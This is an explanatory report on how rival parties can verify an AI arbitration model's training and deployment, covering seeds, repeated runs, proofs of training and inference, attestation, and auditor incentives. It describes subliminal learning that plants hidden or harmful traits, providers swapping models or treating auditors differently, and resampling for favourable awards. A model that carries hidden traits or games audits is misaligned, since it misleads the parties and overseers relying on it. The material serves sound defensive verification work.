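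This leaves the NSA little room to have cheated. Even if the agency could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after each, it had only about a billion (2³⁰) options. The most worrying method that cryptographers had described needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. However, the generator also produced about as many valid seeds that were never published as ones that were, including the 876th candidate for P-256, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why they were passed over.

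Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves even before the discovery, but that the speculation damaged confidence in sound systems. The seeds could be reconstructed only because clock readings have so few possible values. If the NSA had used a better source of randomness, the seeds would have stayed unexplained, and an honest choice would have looked suspicious forever. A joint procedure with one outside body that distrusted the agency would have prevented the problem.

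Parties sometimes prefer a number that nobody chose, such as the digits of π. But somebody still has to choose the constant (π or *e*, for example), the starting digit and the hash function. A party that tries enough natural-looking combinations regains some of the freedom the method was supposed to remove.

### Repeating the run

With the recipe settled, the parties need to know that the developer followed it. The developer could keep a ledger in which every entry includes the hash of the one before, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes such a ledger and states that it does not prove the training was done correctly. A developer can write false entries in it from the start.

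The most direct check is to repeat the training. In refereed delegation, two parties run the same program, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this older idea from cryptography to neural network training.

Suppose Kessler and Dunmore each hire a computing firm to repeat a training run of one million steps. If the hashes of the final weights match, there is no dispute. If they differ, the referee asks both firms for their hashes at step 500,000. The referee then asks about step 750,000 if those hashes match, because the runs diverged later, or step 250,000 if they differ, because the runs had already diverged. Each round halves the range, so about 20 rounds identify the first step at which the runs differ (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

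The referee then recomputes that one step. The firms agree on the weights before it but not after it, so at least one of them must be wrong. In Verde, the firms narrow the dispute further by comparing hashes of the individual operations within the step, such as matrix multiplications, until they find the first one that differs. The referee recomputes only that operation, which reduces its work by a factor of about 100.

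Halving is easy to explain, but it is not the cheapest way to search. Hashing an 8-billion-parameter model and its optimiser state takes about 15 seconds, so hashing it after each of a million steps would take nearly six months on one machine. The firms can instead save a limited number of checkpoints, which are copies of the training state, and rerun only the disputed segment to produce finer ones. If they divide each disputed segment into N parts, the share of the training that each firm repeats is at most

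1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With N = 2, that could mean repeating the entire run. Larger values of N cost much less computing but more storage:

| Parts per round (N) | Rounds for a million steps | Training repeated | Storage for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | Under 6% | A few hundred gigabytes |
| 100 | 3 | Under 1.1% | A few terabytes |

### What repeating the run requires

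The method works only if at least one party follows the recipe honestly. If both cheat in different ways, the referee will expose one of them and accept the other's wrong result. If they cheat in the same way, the referee has no disagreement to investigate. Opposed interests make collusion less likely, but two firms that rent machines from the same data centre could still share a fault. The result also gives little assurance to other builders, who cannot know whether Kessler and Dunmore made a deal.

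The training must also be exactly reproducible, which it normally isn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. With rounding to three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so two honest firms could run the same training and get different weights.

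Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that forces every processor to do arithmetic operations in the same order. With RepOps, training a language model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on one type of processor and 374% longer on an older one with less memory. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. If two firms each did that fine-tuning with RepOps, they would together use about 4.5 times the computing of one ordinary run.

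Cryptographic proofs of training don't need a second trainer, but they take far more computing. Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation being proved.

When Arun and colleagues described RepOps, it worked on only a single processor, whereas developers train large models on thousands. Few parties could afford to repeat the pretraining of such a model anyway. Kessler and Dunmore could more realistically accept a public base model as it is and repeat only the post-training that turned it into an arbitrator. Associations of builders and owners might share the cost, since one check would serve every dispute that used the model. But the check would miss any bias already in the base model, because the original post-training and the repeat would both start from that model.

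### Checking a run without repeating all of it

When repeating the whole training run is too expensive, the developer can try to convince an auditor with less checking. Choi and colleagues call this a proof of training data. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether they are consistent.

Their main test uses the fact that a language model briefly remembers the text it has just been trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

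M = average loss on text held out of training − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If the developer invented the checkpoints, or skipped much of the data it claims to have used, the jump is missing or weaker. Testing 1% of the examples in this way adds about 1.3% to the computing cost of the original run.

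The test cannot reveal data that the developer added secretly, because the auditor doesn't know what text to look for. The auditor can retrain suspicious segments, and in experiments on a small model, GPT-2, this exposed a segment in which 5% of the data came from an undeclared source. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol misses modest additions confined to a few segments and cannot yet detect backdoors, and Kessler fears both. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training.

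A newer system is better at detecting secret additions. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe software that runs alongside the training, records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, and replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. In their tests, it detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time the amount was large enough to matter. With the software running, training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. The public record doesn't disclose the training method, so a developer could use the system without revealing trade secrets.

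Random replay works better when the tampering affects more steps. If k steps depart from the declared recipe, the chance that replay misses all of them is 0.99ᵏ, which is about 5% for 300 steps but 90% for 10. Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly through the run in their tests, so their results are weaker evidence about tampering concentrated in a few steps. If Kessler repeated the whole run, even one altered step would show.

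Their fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine, and they assume the trainer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers who want to compare results, but Kessler has less reason to accept it if Dunmore's allies trained the model.

States that share a river could instead agree on a data centre that both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes giving such a centre the full record of a training run so that it can rerun parts of the training. The paper also suggests having chips occasionally save a snapshot or a hash of the weights they hold, so that a state could not easily invent a record afterwards. It estimated that this logging was one to five years away.

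### What inspecting the data can catch

None of these checks help if the agreed data already favour one party. Kessler's expert can count how often owners won disputes about late notice in the awards used for post-training, and look up who wrote the labels. The expert can also check whether awards containing the owners' contract phrase are unusually harsh on builders. The expert should be able to detect a bias taught by openly slanted examples this way, at least if the dataset is small enough to examine properly.

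Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and inspection of such text can fail badly. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) summarise the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any that referred to the preference and trained a student model, a copy of the original, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

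*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a similar result for cats with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. The share of the model's answers naming the cat rose from 3.1% to 91.1% after it was trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats. The share was 2.9% for a control student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers, so the training procedure alone did not cause the change.

Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and the student started from the same weights, a small enough training step on any text the teacher generated, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

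Gisler and colleagues tested text closer to that in an arbitration dataset. They had teacher models that favored a particular animal paraphrase ordinary sentences, and discarded any paraphrase that another model judged unfaithful. A student model trained on the dolphin-favoring teacher's paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's. Even when the sentences were hostile to dolphins, the effect was 18.1 points. The effect varied a lot between animals, with 11.1 points for eagles, only 2 or 3 for elephants and wolves, and no significant effect for owls.

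These preferences were about animals, and nobody in these experiments tried to pass on a bias in contract disputes. But Cloud and colleagues also passed on broadly harmful behaviour through numbers, so the effect is not limited to harmless preferences. If somebody used a model tuned to favour owners to write neutral summaries of building contracts, and the developer trained the arbitration model on those summaries, Kessler's expert might read every one and find nothing wrong.

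### How far the effect reaches

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student are copies of the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models under various training settings. They counted the runs in which the student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
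|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a teacher from another family therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues also observed it when training all the weights, so avoiding the shortcut is not a reliable defence.

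The preference may travel partly through how often each number appears. When the researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared with the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. An auditor with output from an unbiased version of the teacher might notice the unusual frequencies, but still wouldn't know what preference they carried.

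Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found a way to look for a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of one base model, each on a different dataset from the same teacher model. The skills each copy learns depend on its dataset, but the teacher's trait should appear in every copy to about the same degree.

For example, suppose four datasets move the weights by 8, 8, 2 and 2 units in the direction of some skill, and by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait. The skill has a larger average (5 against 1) but also a much larger variance (9 against 0.01). Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.56 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the trait now dominates. The auditor can exaggerate the resulting direction in the model to see what it does, or remove it.

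The method recovered animal preferences that had passed through seven kinds of task. However, it returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so the auditor has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks, which is doubtful if all the datasets consist of building awards, because a bias towards owners affects how the teacher decides them. Egan and colleagues recommend varied datasets, so Kessler's expert would want the suspected teacher to write about many other subjects as well.

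A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each part of the training data. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it (the teacher) may still work where reading the data fails. Kessler and Dunmore could run the swap test on the teacher and agree to exclude its text if either of them cannot test that model.

### A faithful run of a slanted recipe

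Suppose both companies accept a public base model, read the code, produce the seed together and repeat the post-training. Their final weights match exactly. The training data consist of 5,000 genuine past awards, and in most of them the arbitrators enforced notice clauses strictly. The model will probably do the same, and Kessler will still lose most of its claim because of the missing letter.

The matching weights would rule out an undeclared change during post-training, unless both companies' computing firms made the same one. They would not show that the 5,000 strict awards were a fair choice, or why the developer chose them. Kessler would have to object to the awards when the companies agree on the data, because repeating the run would reproduce the lean exactly.

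## How can the parties know that the audited model is the one in use?

An audit examines one model at one time, but the arbitration service controls the server that produces Kessler's award and could run a different model there. The service could also refuse to show anyone the weights, because a competitor could copy them. The parties then need evidence that the server is running the audited model, even though they cannot inspect the weights or control the server.

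A provider can have commercial reasons to switch models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. An audit gives the provider another motive, because it gains more from a good answer to an auditor than to anyone else. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues note that regulators currently have to notify a platform before they audit it. They also mention criticism of a research collaboration with Meta, after discrepancies emerged between how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during the audit. Such a discrepancy means that the audit may not describe what users received, though it does not establish intent.

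### Checking answers against data the auditor already holds

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a defence that needs only black-box access. The auditor keeps a secret set of cases whose right answers it knows. A provider that alters its answers to look fair will usually have to get some of these cases wrong, so the auditor checks accuracy as well as fairness, and treats answers that are fair but unusually inaccurate as a sign of manipulation.

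Their measure of fairness is demographic parity, which requires two groups to receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Suppose the auditor has 400 labelled disputes, in which owners deserved to win 120 of their 200 claims and builders 80 of theirs. A provider that wants to show equal rates must give at least 40 wrong answers, because each changed answer closes the 20-point gap by half a point. Those 40 errors will stand out if honest models get about 20 of the 400 disputes wrong, but not if they get 80 wrong.

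The auditor must keep secret which answers it would find plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows this can always pass by choosing answers that are both plausible and fair. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know without asking that the provider was unfair.

When the data stay secret, the chance of detection has a geometric form. Treat the answers to n questions as a point in n-dimensional space. The plausible sets of answers form a ball of radius τ around the correct ones, and the fair sets form a flat surface at distance δ from the centre. A manipulating provider moves from its real answers to the nearest point on that surface, and the auditor catches it if that point lies outside the ball. If the provider's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the chance of detection is

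P = 1 − (1 ÷ Wₙ) × [ A + (δ ÷ τ) × (1 − δ² ÷ τ²)^((n − 1) ÷ 2) ]

where A is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to arccos(δ ÷ τ), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. The published theorem has a minus sign before the last term, which must be an error, since it gives a probability of 1.16 when n is 2 and δ is half of τ. With the sign corrected and 100 questions, the chance of detection is about 20% when δ is a tenth of τ, 75% when it is a fifth, and 98% when it is three-tenths. These figures depend on the assumption that all plausible models are equally likely, which an auditor has no way to check.

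Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also simulated audits with between 100 and 5,000 questions, using photographs of celebrities and US census records. They measured how large a gap between groups a provider could hide without exceeding the error rate of the best honest model. When the task was to tell whether a person was smiling, this gap shrank to zero as the number of questions grew. In the other three settings, which included predicting employment from census records, the provider could still hide some of the gap however many questions the auditor asked. Smiling is easy to judge, so honest models make few errors and the extra errors from manipulation are easier to detect. Contested building claims are probably more like the employment task, because experienced arbitrators disagree about them.

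The defence also fails when δ is zero, meaning that the correct answers are already fair, because a provider can then hide its lean by answering correctly. In a swap test, for example, both versions of a dispute have the same correct award. A provider that treats the names equally for the auditor makes no extra errors, so the auditor cannot detect the lean by checking accuracy.

### A published commitment to the weights

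Since the model's answers alone cannot show whether it is the audited one, the parties can ask the provider to commit to one set of weights. The simplest way is to publish a commitment, which here is a single hash computed from the weights and a secret random number. The random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about which model was hashed. A provider of an open model can leave it out, so that anyone who downloads the weights can check them against the hash.

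The method assumes only that nobody can find two different files with the same hash, and hashing even a large model takes seconds or minutes. But it doesn't show which model the server is running. The service could commit to the audited model and then decide Kessler's case with another one. A commitment is therefore useful only if something else connects it to the award.

### Proofs about weights that stay secret

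A zero-knowledge proof can make that connection. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an insurance company might use such proofs. The company first proves to an auditor that the committed model passed a test. Later, with each decision on a claim, it proves to the customer that the same committed model produced that decision. Neither the auditor nor the customer sees the weights.

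Checking such a proof can take much less work than repeating the calculation. The provider expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the provider changed any step, the two sides of some equation will differ almost everywhere, so checking one random point will almost certainly expose the change. The provider must commit to its values before learning which point the verifier will check, so it cannot tailor them to that point. Zero-knowledge versions also mix in random values that conceal the weights.

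The parties must trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but they don't have to trust the provider or its computers. Kessler and Dunmore could each write a checking program and run it on their own machine. The provider does most of the work, because producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model.

### AudiFair and test data that neither side can rig

A proof that a model passed a test can mislead if the provider saw the test cases before committing to a model, because it could have built one that does well on those cases and badly elsewhere. Luck and colleagues therefore require the provider to commit first. The auditor then draws fresh cases at random, and the provider proves how the committed model did on them.

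They also calculate how many cases this takes. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t, and the auditor passes any model whose measured error rate is at most t + δ. A model that passes then has a true error rate of at most t + 2δ, and the chance that this conclusion is wrong is at most

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

for n cases. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, that is about 0.0007. A model that passes a 10% limit with a measured rate of 12% or less would almost certainly have a true rate below 14%. Halving δ to 0.01 takes 40,000 cases.

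But if the auditor alone draws the cases, the provider may suspect that the auditor chose ones that make the model look bad. Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *AudiFair*, deal with this by combining commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, so that dishonest parties cannot manipulate the test data. The coin toss can follow the procedure that Kessler and Dunmore used to produce a seed for training. An audit of the arbitration model along these lines could run as follows:

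1. The two companies and the service agree on a pass mark and on a program that generates disputes from lists of contract terms, causes of delay and sums of money.
2. The service publishes a commitment to its model.
3. All three produce a seed by a coin toss.
4. Each runs the program with that seed and gets the same 10,000 disputes.
5. The service proves that the committed model meets the pass mark on them.

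The safeguards used for the training seed also keep the draw in step 3 random. The parties will instead argue about step 1, because a generator that rarely produces disputes about late notice will rarely test for a lean in them. Generated disputes may also be too similar, in which case 10,000 of them contain less information than the formula assumes.

AudiFair completes the audit before anyone uses the model and needs no data from real users. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) certifies fairness after deployment as well, on the queries that customers send. This covers the cases people actually bring, but a party would be relying on the model before there were enough queries to judge it. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) replaces repeated queries with synthetic or privacy-protected data and is meant to benefit both platform and auditor.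 It suits a cooperative platform better than one that the auditor suspects of cheating.

Masserova and colleagues ran AudiFair on 10,000 cases with ten facts each. Their model was a set of 100 small decision trees, each of which applies at most three yes-or-no tests to a case. Producing the proof took 42 seconds, and checking it took two. All 10,000 decisions together require at most three million such tests, whereas a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

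### How long proofs take for a language model

Proofs for language models have nevertheless become practical for short texts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at more than six minutes for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Two faster systems appeared in November 2026. One is Anthropic's FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other and compares the two.

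| System | Model | Proving time on one processor | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB |

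Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and reports overheads of 10 to 1,000 times. At public computing prices, a 4,096-token proof in Sable costs only 6.4 cents, compared with Kessler's $180,000.

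The length of the text is a bigger obstacle. Sable took 398 seconds for the longest text Solberg reports, which was 16,384 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words. A construction contract can be longer than that even without the accompanying letters and invoices.

The two systems also differ in what they prove and what they reveal. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, including the point at which it stops. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard, but it still accepts a reply that somebody has cut short. Kessler could therefore receive a valid proof for an award that was missing its last page. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model, and so recommends Sable for open models.

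Both systems replace the model developers normally run with a version that uses only whole numbers, and prove that version instead. They do this because rounding can make the original's results vary with the hardware. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, the whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. Despite these close scores, a small lean could appear or vanish in the conversion, so the auditor should run the swap test on the converted model.

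Methods that need less computation prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals a few of them for checking. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers and includes one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. Any sample will expose a provider that swaps in an entirely different model, because every layer will be wrong. But if the provider alters only one layer of 80, a random sample of eight has just a 10% chance of including that layer, rising to more than 99% over 50 awards.

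### Joint computation on secret inputs

In a zero-knowledge audit, the provider learns the test cases. An auditor that wants to keep them secret, as the defence based on prior knowledge requires, can use secure multi-party computation instead. The provider contributes its model and the auditor its data, and they calculate the result together without either seeing the other's input. *PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) is a software library that does this for fairness audits.

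The basic technique is to split each number into random shares. Suppose two servers keep only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. To enter the number 60, its owner gives 743 to one server and 317 to the other, which add up to 1,060 and leave a remainder of 60. Another party enters 25 as 480 and 545. The first server adds its shares and gets 223, and the second gets 862. These add up to 1,085, which leaves 85, the sum of 60 and 25. Neither server learned 60 or 25, because each saw only numbers that look random.

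The secrecy holds only if the servers don't pool their shares, so Kessler would not want the arbitration service to control both servers. Adding secret numbers takes almost no extra work, but multiplying two of them requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers for each token. The technique therefore suits small models far better than a model that reads contracts.

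Joint computation also doesn't show that the provider entered the model it uses. The parties would still need a commitment, a proof that the provider's input matches that commitment, and a further proof with each award.

### Attestation by protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and the files it loads, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. Kessler can check the signature and compare the hash with the one from the audit.

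Attestation takes much less computation than a proof, because the processor does its normal calculations at close to normal speed, and it works for long documents and large models. It can also cover the system prompt and the surrounding software if the protected program loads them and includes them in the hash.

But attestation requires the parties to trust the manufacturer, the design of the chip and the secrecy of the key, even though the party they suspect may have the machine in its own building. In 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD hardware, in some cases including keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a signing key can sign a false statement about which model is running. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless provider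 or a dishonest employee without access to the machine, but less well against a determined owner. Putting the server in a building that both companies can inspect would help.

### What a commitment to the weights leaves out

A proof that the audited weights produced Kessler's award would still be valid if the service had added "construe notice requirements strictly" to the system prompt. The weights are the same, and the model correctly calculated its answer to the text it received. The parties need to fix everything else that affects the answer:

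| What could change | How the parties could fix it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Publish it, or commit to it and show it to the auditor |
| Documents the model looks up | Commit to the whole collection and give both parties a list of what the model retrieved |
| The parties' own papers | Let each party confirm that the prompt contains its papers in full |
| Random choices while writing | Set the seed by a coin toss after the papers are in |
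| Updates | Publish a new commitment for each version and repeat the tests before using it |

A language model can give different awards on different runs, depending on the random seed, so a service that controls the seed could run the case several times and issue the award it prefers. If 30% of runs favour Dunmore, five attempts would give at least one such award 83% of the time, and the proof issued with it would still be valid. Sable derives its random choices from a number that the customer supplies, which prevents this as long as the service runs each case only once per number.

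Forbidding updates to an audited system would make it more secure but less convenient to run. Developers often change prompts and software, sometimes to fix faults that would otherwise remain. With commitments, the service can still make changes, but the parties can detect them. Kessler and Dunmore could agree that the version in use when they filed their papers would decide their case.

### Trusting the measuring equipment

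All these arrangements rely on hardware or software, such as a protected processor or a program that checks proofs. If one party built it, the other has reason to doubt it. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead before the host country dismantles it, but the host must not reveal the warhead's design. A radiation detector could identify the object, but its full readings would expose that design.

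One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the detailed measurement internally and shows only a green or red light. Neither side can trust a device supplied by the other, because the host fears that it secretly stores the readings and the inspector fears that it is rigged to show green. The host also won't let the inspector take the device away for examination after it has been near a warhead. From 2007, scientists from Britain and Norway tried to overcome these problems by designing an information barrier together from simple components.

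Joint design doesn't prevent one side from tampering with a finished device. The usual safeguard is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. If the host rigged one device in ten, there would be only a 10% chance that the inspector would use it, and if the host rigged all ten, dismantling any of them could expose the fraud.

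In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check a warhead without collecting the secret. Suppose a genuine warhead produces 700 counts at a certain point on a detector. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads that point with 300 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The host does the same at every point, so the inspector sees 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake that produces 500 would bring the total to 800. The host could cheat by loading 500 for the fake, but the inspector decides at random which loaded detector goes with the object under test and which with a warhead already known to be genuine. The detector loaded with 500 therefore has an even chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where it would show 1,200. The method still needs one warhead that both sides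 accept as genuine, and detectors that neither has tampered with.

AI systems are easier to verify than warheads in one respect. Checking a zero-knowledge proof takes only software and a copy of the proof, so two rival states can each write their own checker without accepting the other's equipment. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. But states that rely on attestation because proofs are too slow are worse off than the warhead inspectors. An advanced AI chip has billions of components, so dismantling a few samples would be a poor way to find a small hidden change. Only a few companies design such chips, and most of them are in one country.

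Researchers studying agreements between states therefore look for checks that don't all depend on the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that tampered with one would still have to defeat the others. Baker and colleagues add that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them. A separate monitoring device can be much simpler than an AI chip, so two states could more plausibly design it together and inspect random copies. It could record the chips' inputs and outputs, and a data centre that both states trust could rerun a sample of the work, much as it could for training.

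Two states that share a river also depend on equipment outside the computer. A proof can show that the agreed model calculated a forecast from an upstream gauge reading of 340 cubic metres per second, but not that the reading was accurate. Because the upstream state maintains the gauge, the downstream state would need access to it or a gauge of its own.

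## What happens to an audit when the auditor has a stake in the result?

Even when both sides trust the equipment, somebody has to choose the test cases, set the thresholds and write the report. An auditor who gains or loses by the result tends to make those choices in the client's favour. Experiments outside AI have measured this effect, and one of them removed most of it by changing how auditors were hired, paid and checked.

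### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules look strict on paper. The regulator recertifies auditors every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

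*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that these audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They picked 233 at random and changed four things:

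1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

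The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of these factories so the researchers could compare the two systems. The table shows the share of readings for dust from boiler chimneys that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor would put an invented number.

| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
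|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, at random | 39% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of dust readings were above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, these auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. Under the new system, that gap fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 points, so some false reporting remained, as the table shows.

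The factories under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut the most. The regulator had a record of acting on violations, and had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that an AI audit, too, only produces information for others to act on. If the arbitration service could ignore a finding that its model favours owners, an honest auditor would not help Kessler much.

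In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm could file honest reports for the central fund and false ones for a factory. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it came from the terms of the work and not from a better choice of auditors.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the researchers estimated that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Surprise checks would have given auditors another reason to do the work. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence, though not from a randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy improved reports further.

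This kind of reform is easier to apply to pollution than to hidden tuning, because a college can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare its reading with the auditor's. No equally simple measurement shows whether an arbitration model has a hidden bias.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

The auditors in Gujarat worked for the company they were auditing. Kessler's expert would work for one party in a dispute, as expert witnesses do in court. Opposing witnesses often disagree in ways that favor their clients, but this doesn't prove that being hired changed their opinions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers look for experts who already seem likely to support them.

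Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to remove this selection. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard risk tests in return for coming back about three weeks later to score sex offenders' files, at $100 per file. The 108 who returned each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They then all scored the same three main files. Only four of the experts guessed that the case was invented.

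One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which gives a score out of 40. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution scored the same offenders about 3 points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defence. The researchers also compared every possible pair of one prosecution expert and one defence expert, since a trial would set two such experts against each other. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than 6 points higher. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairs.

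The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That is large given that the experts had a short meeting and a fee of a few hundred dollars that did not depend on their scores.

The difference was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which relies more on recorded facts and less on judgment. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes later research suggesting that the quality of the evidence also matters. Both results suggest that an expert's loyalties matter more when the method leaves more to interpretation. Kessler's expert would have little to interpret when counting the results of a swap test with agreed cases, but much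 more when deciding whether a pattern in the model's internal activity means that the model favours owners.

The experiment had no group that believed it was working for a neutral body, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Murrie and colleagues conclude only that "some" experts showed the effect. An average difference of 3 points could come from a small shift in every expert's scores or a large shift in a few experts' scores.

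The experts did not recognise the bias in themselves. After they saw how their scores compared, Murrie asked them who was most vulnerable to it. Pacific Standard reports that public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones.

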